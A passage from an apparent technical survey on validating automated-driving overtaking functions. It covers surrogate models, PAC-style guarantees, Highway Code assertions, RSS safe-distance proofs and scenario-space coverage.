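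The true boundary is a curved surface, which a tree can only approximate with steps parallel to the axes. More splits make the steps finer, but they also make the conditions longer and require more data, since even 1,000 random runs put only about 36 in the third row. A better solution is to give the tree the distance left over at the end of the manoeuvre as an additional input. Two splits then describe the region exactly: the function fails if the initial distance is at least 350 m and the distance left over is negative. However, engineers would need to understand the manoeuvre well enough to think of that quantity.

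### Boxes, forests and Gaussian processes

Box-finding methods look only for boxes with many failures, whereas a decision tree has to describe the whole space. The patient rule induction method, for example, starts with the whole space and repeatedly cuts a thin slice off one side, each time choosing the slice whose removal most raises the share of failures in the remaining box. If the cutting stops early, the box is large but still contains many passing runs. Further cuts shrink it until nearly every run left in it fails.

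In the worked example, no single box both covers the failures well and contains few safe runs. The smallest box containing all the failures has lead speeds above 15.6 m/s and distances from 350 to 660 m, but only 22% of its runs fail. In the box with lead speeds above 18.75 m/s, oncoming speeds above 21 m/s and distances from 350 to 440 m, every run fails, but it holds only 22% of the failing volume. Engineers who want to forbid every dangerous overtake need something like the first box, while the second is more convenient for studying what goes wrong.

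A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random selection of the runs. Averaging smooths out the steps in the prediction and makes it less sensitive to individual runs, but the forest is too complex to read as a single condition. Nabhan, Schoenauer and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing coverage of simulated driving scenarios for the autonomous vehicle*, used a forest to spread their search across the parameter space of a car-following scenario. They looked for a scenario that the forest predicted would fail and that was as far as possible from all known failures. They then tested it, added the result to the data and refitted the forest.

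A Gaussian process estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, so it can leave points undecided. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, level set estimation, which puts an interval around each prediction. A point counts as decided if its whole interval is on one side of the limit between passing and failing.

The model from the previous section had seen three runs, at lead speeds of 10, 14 and 19 m/s. A positive shortfall means a collision. With intervals of 1.96 standard deviations, its predictions are:

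| Lead speed | Predicted shortfall | Class | True shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | −120 ± 57 m | pass | −96 m |
| 15 m/s | +6 ± 46 m | undecided | −20 m |
| 17 m/s | +130 ± 80 m | fail | +63 m |
| 20 m/s | +196 ± 60 m | fail | +310 m |

Three runs are enough to classify every lead speed except those between about 14.5 and 16.2 m/s, a range that contains the true boundary of 15.6 m/s. All these classifications are correct. But at 20 m/s the true shortfall is well outside the interval, because the distance needed rises more steeply there than the model allows. The intervals are reliable only if the model's assumption about this steepness holds. The method also requires a score that changes continuously, without the jump at the 350 m threshold.

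Gaussian processes can divide a space with several parameters in the same way. *SCOUT* (2025) mentions GUARD, a method that uses Gaussian processes to partition scenario spaces without first laying a grid over them.

### Placing new runs where the model is unsure

Simulating another overtake at a lead speed of 12 m/s would add little, since the model already expects it to pass. A run at 15 m/s would shrink the undecided range. Winkelmann, Kohlhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios*, turned this idea into a formula. If P is the predicted probability that a scenario fails, they draw new scenarios with a density proportional to

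1 − 2 × |P − 0.5|.

This is 1 where the model gives even odds and 0 where it is certain.

The study tested four types of model on emergency braking, car following, lane keeping and parking scenarios with 5 to 20 parameters. For parking, 10,000 evenly spread runs would contain only about ten critical ones, too few for any of the models to learn from. Using the formula to choose new runs improved the predictions of critical scenarios so much that the worst model trained this way often beat the best one trained on evenly spread runs.

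Decision trees can also guide new runs. *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning* (Aliashrafi Jodat, 2026) uses regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class, to place tests near the border between passing and failing. Another method in the thesis reduces the number of simulations by accepting a surrogate model's prediction when its error band lies entirely on the passing side. It runs the simulator when the band includes both outcomes.

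These methods refine possible boundaries that the model has already predicted. If the model incorrectly predicts with high confidence that a small failure region elsewhere is safe, the methods place no runs there. Some evenly spread or random runs are therefore still necessary.

### False safe and false unsafe predictions

A prediction is false safe if the model predicts a pass but the run fails, and false unsafe if the reverse happens. A false unsafe prediction leads to an unnecessary simulation or, if it ends up in a guard rule, prevents an overtake that the car could have completed. A false safe prediction can lead engineers to leave a dangerous region alone.

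Overall accuracy counts both mistakes equally and says very little if failures are rare. In the worked example, a model that always predicts a pass is right 95.7% of the time and finds no failures at all. The decision tree can do better, and how well it does depends on when engineers count one of its parts as unsafe:

| Prediction | Failures found | False safe | False unsafe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
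| Always pass | 0% | 4.3% | 0% | 95.7% |
| Unsafe if over half of the runs fail | 68% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 97.9% |
| Unsafe if over 5% of the runs fail | 79% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 91.6% |

False predictions are given as shares of the whole space. The model in the last row misses the fewest failures. Choosing a model by accuracy would rule it out, because its accuracy is the lowest in the table and is even lower than that of always predicting a pass.

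Nabhan and colleagues report an accuracy of 96% for a neural network that replaced the simulator in their experiments. If 4% of scenarios failed, always predicting a pass would also be 96% accurate, so the result is hard to interpret without the share of scenarios that failed.

One remedy is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures and the share of passes that the model predicts correctly. The three rows score 50%, 83% and 86% on this measure. Bulat and colleagues score driving programs in a similar way, averaging the share of passable situations in which the program gets through cleanly and the share of blocked ones in which it stops. A program that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5. Their rule-based expert scored 0.74, and the best learned program, TFv6, scored 0.60.

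The last few failures tend to be the hardest to predict. When Winkelmann and colleagues set their models to find 90% of critical scenarios, the scenarios flagged by three of the four model types were at least a hundred times as likely to be critical as randomly drawn ones. To find the remaining 10%, the models had to flag so many harmless scenarios that they were sometimes no better than random choice.

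In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the failure region that a Gaussian process learned for a simulated quadrotor also left out some of the points that actually failed. In a car-following example from the same paper, the failures filled only a small area near the edge of the space, where ordinary random sampling would probably miss most of them.

### How a surrogate model can carry a guarantee

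None of these models comes with a promise about its mistakes. It is possible to add one by measuring the surrogate's error on fresh random runs. Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, did this for complete driving programs. Their method works as follows:

1. Define a score for each scenario, such as the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user, and a limit τ that it must not fall below.
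2. Train a small neural network to predict the score.
3. Draw K new scenarios at random and simulate them. Let λ be the largest difference between the predicted and the simulated score.
4. Check whether the predicted score minus λ is at least τ everywhere in the scenario space.

The third step rests on the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. Let q be the error that the network exceeds in exactly 1% of scenarios. The largest error in the sample is smaller than q only if all K scenarios come from the other 99%, and the probability of that is 0.99^K. With 688 scenarios, it is below 0.1%. So with 99.9% confidence, the network is wrong by more than λ in at most 1% of scenarios. Here the error rate ε is 1%, and the significance level η, the chance that the whole statement is wrong, is 0.1%. The researchers use a more general theorem that requires

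K ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/η) + 1),

which comes to 1,582 scenarios.

The fourth step needs no sampling. The network consists of many linear pieces, so verification programs can prove a lower bound on its output for the entire space. They could not do this for the driving program itself, which is far too large. If the check succeeds, every scenario in which the network's error is at most λ is safe. It follows with 99.9% confidence that at least 99% of scenarios are safe.

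If 688 random runs all pass, the same reasoning gives the same 99% with the same confidence and needs no neural network, so the surrogate does not improve these percentages. The surrogate adds information about the exceptions, which can occur only where its error is larger than λ, and shows which parts of the space have little margin.

In 2022 the researchers applied the method to LAV, a driving program for CARLA, with a limit of 0.1 m. They proved three of ten cases safe, one with a vehicle ahead that brakes and two with a pedestrian walking ahead. A failed proof did not mean LAV had failed. In the other braking case, for example, the network predicted a distance of 5.5 m for the supposed counterexample, but the proof failed because λ was 6.9 m, which made the guaranteed distance negative.

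The error bound could be large because LAV sometimes stopped in the middle of the road for no reason. The researchers found 27 such runs in two scenarios with 3,000 runs each and discarded them. In one pedestrian case, discarding them reduced λ from 13.4 m to 0.7 m, and the proof succeeded. The resulting guarantee does not cover the unexplained stops.

### QuantiVA and the InterFuser driving program

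The successor method divides the scenario space when a proof fails. *QUANTIVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tests it on InterFuser, the end-to-end autopilot that had accidents in 16% of its lane-change tests. Each scenario has up to 12 parameters, eight of which describe the weather and the position of the sun. The limit is 0.2 m.

QuantiVA first tries to improve the surrogate by adding 110 runs and retraining it, up to six times. Most of these runs are random, and the rest are near the worst predictions or where the surrogate predicts extreme scores. If there is still no proof, QuantiVA cuts the space in half along the parameter with the most influence on the prediction, measured by SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. It then starts again in each half and can cut each of these once more. Every part receives one of three labels:

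- Model-safe: the proof with the surrogate succeeded.
- Sample-safe: the proof failed, but no simulated run violated the limit.
- Unsafe: at least one simulated run violated the limit.

(The researchers call the first two "PAC-model safe" and "PAC safe", short for "probably approximately correct".) An unsafe label therefore always comes with a confirmed counterexample, unlike in 2022.

| Situation | First case | Second case |
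|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | sample-safe, half of it model-safe | model-safe |
| Pedestrian walks ahead | sample-safe, a quarter of it model-safe | model-safe |
| Pedestrian crosses | unsafe | sample-safe |
| Vehicle cuts in | unsafe | unsafe |
| Vehicle runs a red light | unsafe | not tested |

Splitting the space helped even where it did not produce a safe part. In the unsafe pedestrian crossing, one half had 591 counterexamples and the other had 144. In the first braking case, splitting reduced λ from 8.2 m to 1.3 m in one half.

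As a check, the researchers used a genetic algorithm to search for failures in the four braking and walking-pedestrian cases, spending up to 14 days on each. It found none in the two model-safe cases, after 4,590 and 6,480 runs. In the sample-safe case with a pedestrian ahead, it found six in 3,150 runs, all outside the quarter that was model-safe. These failures do not contradict the sample-safe label, which allows up to 1% of scenarios to fail.

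The surrogate's large errors also exposed flaws that a search for collisions would probably have missed. InterFuser stopped for red lights that were still far away and for one that did not exist, and it braked repeatedly for the same stop line. These actions keep the car away from other road users, so they count as safe when safety is scored by distance. But they made InterFuser hard to predict, and the researchers examined these runs because the surrogate fitted them badly.

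An average case took 390 hours, nearly all of it spent on simulation. Training, proving and calculating SHAP values took about four minutes of that time.

### Exceptions, ranges and repeated attempts

An error rate of 1% is high for overtaking. The planner tested by Pagojus and colleagues crashed once in 223 overtakes, so it is true that at least 99% of its runs were safe. By the formula above, an error rate of one in a million would require about 15.8 million runs. These would take roughly 70 years to simulate at QuantiVA's 2.3 minutes per run, although many computers could share the work.

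The 1% is also relative to the distribution from which the scenarios were drawn, which here is uniform over fairly narrow ranges. In the braking cases, the vehicle ahead drives at only 2 to 2.5 m/s and starts 15 to 20 m away, so the proofs don't cover a vehicle braking from 20 m/s. Under another distribution, the exceptions could be much more common. After a split, the 1% applies to each part separately, and the exceptions may all lie in one corner of that part.

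All of this requires independent random runs. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) compares three ways of deriving such guarantees from data, and all three assume independent samples from one distribution. Runs from a directed search can help train the surrogate, but its error must be measured on a fresh sample of independent random runs.

Repeated attempts also weaken the confidence. QuantiVA can try up to six times in each of up to seven parts (the whole space, two halves and four quarters), or up to 42 times in total. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of relying on an error bound that is too small, so the chance that at least one does could be as high as 4.2%. Keeping the overall chance at 0.1% would require a stricter significance level for each attempt. By the same formula, this raises the sample from 1,582 to about 2,330 runs, a moderate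 increase compared with that needed to lower the error rate.

Finally, the method assumes that a scenario gives the same result every time it is simulated. But runs in CARLA are not fully repeatable, so a scenario near the boundary may pass once and fail the next time. If the sampled runs include the same random variation, the guarantee holds on average over all runs, but a particular scenario may still fail on some of them.

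## Rules written by people, and proofs that rest on them

The models in the previous section only show where a driving function fails. People then change the function by writing guard rules. They also need rules earlier in the process to define which runs count as overtakes and to decide which overtakes pass.

### Defining an overtake

OpenSCENARIO DSL, a language published by ASAM, lets users describe what should happen in a scenario without specifying how. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with ROADLOGIC* (Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source program that turns such descriptions into simulations. A logic solver makes a coarse plan for all vehicles, a motion planner turns the plan into drivable paths, and a monitor checks whether the finished run satisfies the description.

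Their description of an overtake has three parts. The rear car starts 10 to 20 m behind the other car in the same lane and moves to a lane further left. It then pulls ahead by up to 10 m. Finally, it is back in the other car's lane, 5 to 10 m in front.

One of the generated runs met all these conditions without being an overtake. The rear car moved from the middle lane to the left lane and passed, but it never moved back. The slower car then changed into the left lane behind it. Bartocci and colleagues corrected the description by requiring the slower car to be in the same lane at the start and end. This rules out the run they found, but it still allows one in which the slower car leaves its lane and comes back, because the new condition applies only at those two moments.

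The stricter description is also harder to satisfy, because it fixes the slower car's lane and the rear car therefore has to change lanes twice. Planning took far longer for this scenario than for the other six, and many attempts timed out when the researchers also varied the starting conditions. All 70 runs generated in the basic experiment satisfied their descriptions, but the false overtake would have satisfied its description too.

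RoadLogic's motion planner drives every vehicle and there is no oncoming traffic, so these runs do not test an overtaking function. The same mistake could still distort such a test. If the lead vehicle moves over, the ego vehicle never has to return to its lane. A run without that return would count as a successful overtake and lower the failure rate.

### Turning the Highway Code into assertions

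Once a run counts as an overtake, an assertion can check it. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, derived assertions from the UK Highway Code, which is written for human drivers. They stored all vehicle positions in a database at every time step and wrote each assertion as a query on that database.

Some clauses translate almost directly. Rule 163 tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. Harper and colleagues turned this into a condition on the distance to the lead vehicle, which must exceed the ego's stopping distance whenever the ego overlaps the centre line. The rule itself gives no distance, so the stopping distance was their choice. They fitted a formula to the Highway Code's own table:

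stopping distance = 0.3v + (0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²),

with v in miles per hour and the result in metres. The first term is the distance covered while the driver reacts, and the bracket is the braking distance. The formula gives about 17 m at 25 mph and 71 m at 60 mph.

This assertion has to apply only while the ego is pulling out. The ego also overlaps the centre line on its way back, when the lead vehicle is behind it and a gap of 71 m would be pointless. If the assertion applied then too, many ordinary overtakes would fail it.

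Rule 162 is harder to translate because it says drivers should make sure "the road is sufficiently clear ahead" before overtaking, and how much road is sufficient depends on the whole manoeuvre. Harper and colleagues therefore modelled all three phases of the overtake. Their model gives a safe distance ahead, which is how far away the oncoming vehicle must be when the ego starts to cross the centre line. This distance includes the oncoming vehicle's stopping distance and depends on the vehicles' speeds, the gaps to the lead vehicle before and after the pass, and the angles at which the ego steers out and back. An "aggressive" overtake, with small gaps and sharp angles, needs less room than a "relaxed" one.

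They tested the assertion on three runs in CARLA. The ego passed a parked car at 25 mph on a fixed path, while another car approached at the same speed from a different starting point in each run. The assertion then compared the actual distance with the distance required for each of three driving styles:

| Run | Distance when pulling out | Relaxed | Nominal | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76.4 m | fail | pass | pass |
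| Near miss, under 1 m | 58.3 m | fail | fail | pass |
| Collision | 35.6 m | fail | fail | fail |

The ego's fixed path corresponded roughly to the nominal style, and the verdicts in that column are all correct. The aggressive style requires only 40.0 m, so its assertion passes a run in which the cars missed each other by less than a metre. The relaxed assertion fails a safe run. Testers who do not know the function's intended driving style must therefore guess it or assume the most cautious one and accept false alarms. The three runs also do not test the exact threshold, since any nominal requirement between 58.3 and 76.4 m would have produced the same verdicts.

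A check made when the ego vehicle pulls out cannot detect a vehicle that appears later. Harper and colleagues illustrated this with a video of a human driver who began to overtake and had to abort when an oncoming car emerged from behind a dip and a slight bend. They drew a "danger space" in front of each car, equal in length to its stopping distance, and checked in every video frame whether these spaces overlapped or contained another vehicle. The video did not record speeds, so they assumed that every vehicle travelled at the speed limit. The three assertions about the oncoming car failed together about six seconds into the manoeuvre, as soon as the car became visible. The assertions switched back to passing for a few frames because light rain and the car's small image interfered with object detection.

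If both cars drive at 60 mph, their danger spaces start to overlap when they are about 143 m apart, less than three seconds before they would meet. This is enough warning for an emergency, but it cannot replace a correct decision at the start. Harper and colleagues trace the driver's mistake to treating the road as free because no car was visible. The driver should have treated only the visible distance as available.

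Some clauses cannot be checked from outside the car. For example, vehicle positions do not show whether a driving function checked its blind spot before deciding to pull out. A function that never overtakes would also do well on safety assertions alone, so Harper and colleagues propose adding assertions about performance. In their example, refusing to overtake is too cautious if the ego vehicle's time to collision would have stayed above 2.5 seconds throughout the manoeuvre.

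### Ranking rules that conflict

Sometimes a run can satisfy one rule only by breaking another, so engineers need to decide which matters more. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 driving rules as formulas and sorted them into ranked groups. Safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions, come first, followed by rules about keeping to the road and its correct side, and finally rules about progress and passenger comfort.

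Breaking a rule adds 2^m penalty points, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With four strictly ranked rules, the penalties are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the first rule is worse than breaking all the others together. In one simulated scenario, an oncoming car turned left across the ego vehicle's path at an intersection. The ego vehicle hit the car in one run, and in another avoided the collision by swerving onto the wrong side and off the road. It broke three rules in each run, so a plain count would score the runs equally, but the ranking treats the collision as worse.

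Chang and colleagues compared their ranking with a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two ways to drive through the same situation. The ranking matched 80.9% of these choices. Individual annotators typically agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room for improvement. The results also depended on the exact wording of the rules. When the researchers required only the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road, the ranking gave a different result in 69 comparisons.

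None of this was specific to overtaking, and the default ranking would not suit it. Overtaking on a two-lane road always breaks the rule about keeping to the correct side and gains only progress, which ranks lower, so staying behind would always rank higher. Moving progress above all the road rules, as Chang and colleagues suggest for emergency vehicles, would also allow overtaking where it is forbidden. A narrower solution is to suspend the correct-side rule during a permitted overtake and otherwise keep the ranking unchanged.

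Their failure search also shows how the number of rules affects a failure rate. In common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, a simple rule-based planner broke at least one rule in 76.6% of runs. Since the rules include lane keeping and comfort, most of these runs may have been harmless.

### From a failure region to a guard rule

In the worked example, the decision tree predicts failures when the lead vehicle is faster than 18.3 m/s and the oncoming vehicle is 350 to 500 m away. Engineers could copy this condition into the software as a guard rule, but the function would still fail with a lead vehicle at 17 m/s or an oncoming vehicle at 550 m. They first need to find the cause of the failures, which here is the small difference in speed between the ego vehicle and the lead vehicle.

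The rule can use only what the car can measure or calculate while driving. A simulator knows how much distance will be left at the end of the manoeuvre, but the car has to predict it from its own speed v_e, the lead vehicle's speed v_l, and the oncoming vehicle's speed v_o and distance D. The rule then forbids pulling out unless

D ≥ (v_e + v_o) × 60 / (v_e − v_l).

If no oncoming vehicle is visible, D has to be the distance the car can see and v_o an assumed speed. With a sensor range of 250 m, an ego speed of 25 m/s and an assumed oncoming speed of 30 m/s, the rule permits overtaking only vehicles slower than 11.8 m/s, or about 42 km/h. On many rural roads, the car would rarely overtake anything except tractors and bicycles.

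The rule also needs a margin for measurement errors. Suppose the lead speed may be wrong by 0.5 m/s, the oncoming speed by 1 m/s and the distance by 10 m. With an oncoming vehicle at 25 m/s, the worst combination of errors raises the required distance from 300 to 332 m for a lead vehicle at 15 m/s, and from 500 to 566 m for one at 19 m/s. A fixed margin of 32 m would therefore be too small for the faster lead vehicle. Putting the worst plausible measurements into the formula is safer than adding a constant to its result. Even then, the rule assumes that the ego drives at a constant speed.

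Engineers also have to check the new rule against existing ones. For example, an existing rule may abort the overtake whenever the oncoming vehicle comes too close. If it applies when the ego is level with a lead vehicle driving at 15 m/s, aborting is more dangerous than finishing. Finishing the overtake takes another 3 s and, with an oncoming vehicle at 25 m/s, uses up 150 m of the gap. Braking at 5 m/s² to a speed of 5 m/s and then letting the lead vehicle pull ahead takes about 7 s and uses up about 250 m. The abort rule must therefore stop applying at some point in the overtake, after which the function should complete the manoeuvre.

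The flickering assertions in the video study suggest another conflict. If a guard rule can change its decision with every camera frame, the ego vehicle may waver across the centre line. One remedy is to abort the manoeuvre at the first credible warning but resume it only after the road has been clear for some time.

After adding the rule, engineers rerun all the old tests. The tests that failed before show whether the rule prevents the failures it was written for, and the tests that passed show whether it causes new failures or forbids safe overtakes. Engineers also need fresh random runs, because a rule written to fit known failures will do well on those failures.

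The assertion that checks these runs should not use the same formula as the guard rule. If both contain the same mistake, every run that the guard permits will also pass the test. Measuring the distance actually left when the ego is back in its lane avoids this problem.

### Deciding when to abort

A guard rule for pulling out relies on a prediction, so the function also needs a way to abort if the prediction is wrong. Palatti and colleagues wrote this decision as a small set of rules in their 2021 planner. The planner is always in one of four states: keeping its lane, following, overtaking or aborting. It switches from overtaking to aborting when it predicts a collision before the end of the manoeuvre. It then aims for a position behind the lead vehicle and a speed below that vehicle's.

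In the main simulation, the lead vehicle drove at 5 m/s and the ego vehicle had a target speed of 10 m/s. The ego vehicle began to overtake at 9.9 s, aborted at 12.8 s, tried again at 23.7 s and had completed the overtake by 30.6 s. Palatti and colleagues repeated the scenario at speeds of up to 20 m/s and report that the ego vehicle overtook or aborted successfully every time. They do not report the number of runs or a collision rate, so the results show that the car can abort an overtake but not how reliably it decides to do so. The planner also assumes that the car can detect other vehicles only within 20 m. If the ego vehicle and an oncoming vehicle both drive at 10 m/s, they close that distance in one second.

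Palatti and colleagues expected such hand-written rules to be either too cautious or too optimistic in complex traffic and suggested adding machine learning. Malayjerdi and colleagues did this in 2022 by using reinforcement learning to train a neural network to choose between following, overtaking and aborting, while OpenPlanner, an existing open-source program, still planned the path. The network received rewards for progress and for ending in the correct lane, a large penalty for an accident and small penalties for frequent lane changes.

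The researchers compared it with OpenPlanner alone in 3,000 simulated scenarios on a two-lane road with an oncoming vehicle. They report what share of the crashes involved each vehicle. If every unsuccessful run was a crash, the numbers are roughly:

| Result | OpenPlanner alone | With the learned decision |
|---|---|---|
| Successful overtakes | 52.7% | 92.2% |
| Crashes with the oncoming vehicle | 1,185 | 41 |
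| Crashes with the lead vehicle | 227 | 193 |

Almost all of the improvement concerns the oncoming vehicle, as one would expect from the ability to abort. But only the learned version had an abort action, so the comparison does not show that learning was necessary. A fairer comparison would have used a rule-based planner that can also abort, such as the one from 2021. Even though the other vehicles drove at only 1 to 3 m/s, 7.8% of overtakes failed.

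The researchers also tried the network on an automated shuttle with two real cars. The shuttle aborted with 20 m to spare when the oncoming car drove at 10 km/h, but with 8.1 m at 20 km/h. These are single trials, but the smaller margin at the higher speed is a bad sign for a method intended for faster roads.

An expert can partly inspect the learned decision. For fixed speeds, Malayjerdi and colleagues drew a map that shows which action the network chooses for each position of the two other vehicles. With more vehicles or varying speeds, there would soon be too many maps to check by hand.

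### Safe distances and what a proof adds

A proof, unlike a set of simulations, can cover every scenario that meets its assumptions. The best-known driving rules for such proofs are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at the company Mobileye and presented in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, since a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it.

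For one car following another, the minimum safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The worst case is that the front car brakes at rate B while the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds and then brakes at rate b. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

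For example, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 40 m if both cars drive at 20 m/s.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction. While the distance is safe, the rear car may drive in any way within its limits. If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must start braking at rate b or harder within the response time, and continue until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. By the definition of d, there was just enough room for this when the distance became unsafe, so the cars don't collide in the meantime. Afterwards, the rear car is in a situation the proof has already covered. The argument applies to all speeds and distances, including those between the points of any grid.

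It also assumes that the front car will not brake harder than B or drive backwards. With B set to 6 m/s², the safe distance in the example falls to 32 m, but a driver who brakes at 8 m/s² could then cause a collision. If B is infinite, the rear car must treat the front car as stationary, and the distance rises to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set such values because they determine what drivers may expect of each other. The rear car must also be able to brake at rate b, which may not be possible on ice.

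For two cars approaching each other in the same lane, the safe distance must allow both to stop:

d = ½(v₁ + u₁)ρ + u₁² / (2b₁) + ½(v₂ + u₂)ρ + u₂² / (2b₂),

where u₁ = v₁ + aρ and u₂ = v₂ + aρ are the speeds after the response time. Car 1 drives in its proper direction and car 2 is on the wrong side, so RSS expects car 2 to brake harder. With both cars at 25 m/s, b₁ = 3 m/s², b₂ = 4 m/s² and the other values as before, the distance is about 223 m.

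This formula requires a very large gap if it is used on its own as a guard rule for overtaking. In the worked example, passing a lead vehicle at 15 m/s takes 300 m. If the ego also had to stay 223 m from the oncoming vehicle until it was back in its lane, it would need a gap of 523 m when pulling out. The formula assumes that the only escape is to brake to a standstill, although an overtaking car can usually drop back behind the lead vehicle or finish the manoeuvre. The proof for a less cautious rule would have to include these escapes.

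### Checking the proof and applying it to an unproved function

Written proofs can contain mistakes, so researchers have had computers check RSS proofs. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, modelled two cars in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, combining discrete decisions about acceleration with equations for the cars' continuous motion. For cars driving in the same direction, the proof relies on a condition that holds throughout the drive: if both cars braked now, the rear car would stop before reaching the point where the front car stops.

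The model permits many ways of driving, and a real controller has to choose one. Strauss and Mitsch therefore prove that a specific controller does only what the model allows, and then translate the controller into Python in a way that preserves the proof. They also derive monitors from the model, which check whether successive measurements are consistent with it. If the front car brakes harder than assumed, a monitor can detect that the proof no longer applies. The same monitors can measure in simulation how close a run comes to violating the model.

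A learned driving function is usually too complex for such a proof. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, avoid proving anything about it by using a simplex architecture. An advanced controller, which may be a black box, drives most of the time. A simple baseline controller can carry out one safe response, such as braking. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when the condition for that response is about to fail, and switches back only once the condition holds with a margin. The proof needs to cover only the baseline controller, the switching and the car's motion.

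In their case study, Eberhart and colleagues prove what a combination of two rules guarantees for a car that pulls over to the side of the road. The first rule guarantees that the car reaches its stopping place without a collision, provided that the other vehicles keep their speed. If they do not, the car falls back on the RSS rule for following another car, which guarantees that it avoids a collision but not that it reaches its stopping place.

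For overtaking, the baseline controller would need to drop back behind the lead vehicle before the point of no return and complete the pass after that point. The decision module would have to intervene while one of these options was still certain to work. Whether either works depends on the oncoming vehicle's speed, so the proof would need upper limits on that vehicle's speed and acceleration. The proof for pulling over does not provide these limits, because each driving situation needs its own rule and proof.

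### Too cautious, or blind to some cases?

The main objection to written rules is that they can be too cautious and too permissive at the same time. The guard rule for a car with 250 m sensors forbids many overtakes that would be safe. It would also permit an unsafe overtake if a second slow vehicle filled the space the ego needs to return to, because the formula includes only one lead vehicle. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that excessive caution confuses other drivers and blocks traffic.

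Learned decisions can also have both faults, but they are easier to find and correct in a written rule. An engineer can see that the rule assumes an oncoming speed of 30 m/s, calculate how many overtakes this forbids, and change the value. The rules for human drivers also contain experience that a scenario space may lack. Rule 162 of the Highway Code requires a suitable gap in front of the vehicle to be overtaken, which the formula with one lead vehicle leaves out. Reading the Code before choosing the parameters would have revealed this omission without the need for simulation.

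A proof also holds between the tested points, but only for correct inputs. A proof about the planner would not have prevented any of the 11 sensing failures in the overtaking study by Pagojus and colleagues.

Engineers can test the assumptions about other drivers separately, often without simulating an overtake. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen oncoming vehicles on a road drives faster than 30 m/s, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 does. If a guard rule's proof depends on this limit, engineers then need far fewer simulations to cover the speeds below it and can concentrate their runs on sensor errors, unusual vehicles and the rare driver who exceeds the limit.

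## How the uncovered part of the scenario space shrinks from one iteration to the next

After changing the function, engineers simulate it again and check whether the uncovered region has shrunk. The result depends on what they count as uncovered.

Part of the scenario space may be uncovered because nobody has simulated it. It may also be uncovered because the runs there are inconclusive. For example, a surrogate model's error band may include both passing and failing, or the same scenario may pass four times and fail once, as in LMDrive's merging test. Other parts are uncovered because the runs clearly fail but no rule yet forbids the manoeuvre there.

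Untested parts of the scenario space need new runs, undecided parts need repeated runs or a better model, and failing parts need a rule or a repair. A single percentage for all three doesn't show which of this work remains. The failing part often grows in the first rounds because the simulations reveal existing failures. This is progress in the terms of ISO 21448, since scenarios move from Area 3 (unknown hazardous) to Area 2 (known hazardous).

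### Scenario space volume

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) defines the volume of a scenario space as the product of the lengths of its continuous ranges and the numbers of options for its discrete parameters. The worked example has a volume of 10 × 15 × 700 = 105,000. Adding two discrete parameters with two options each, lead vehicle type and day or night, would raise it to 420,000. The covered share is the volume in which engineers have verified safety, divided by the total volume.

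A simulated scenario fixes every parameter, so it is a point with no volume. Even a million simulated scenarios cover 0% of the space unless engineers assume something about the scenarios between them. Zhao and colleagues assign each run a small box that extends a tolerance w_i to either side in every continuous parameter i. The volume of this box is the product of the widths 2w_i, and dividing the volume of the whole space by this gives the number of runs needed.

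With tolerances of 1.25 m/s for the lead speed, 2.5 m/s for the oncoming speed and 50 m for the distance, each box has a volume of 1,250, and 84 well-placed runs fill the space. Halving all three tolerances raises the number of runs to 672. The 160-run grid from the section on systematic simulation has steps equal to the box widths, so its boxes fill the space too. The function that may not overtake vehicles faster than 17 m/s passes all 160 runs, so its covered share is 100%, although it fails in 0.11% of the space.

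The tolerances need a justification, such as a limit on how quickly the outcome can change. In *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) ask how many scenarios are enough to validate an operational design domain. They assume that small changes in the traffic situation have limited effects and that disturbances such as road gradients and air resistance stay within known bounds.

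Weng and colleagues also distinguish validation from quantification. Validation checks a given claim, for example that the function is safe whenever the oncoming vehicle is at least 350 m away. Quantification searches for a part of the domain where such a claim holds. In the worked example, the 350 m claim is false, and the smallest distance that is safe at all speeds is 660 m. Quantification is harder, and Weng and colleagues show that some plausible procedures for it can fail even with infinitely many scenarios.

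### Counting categories instead of volume

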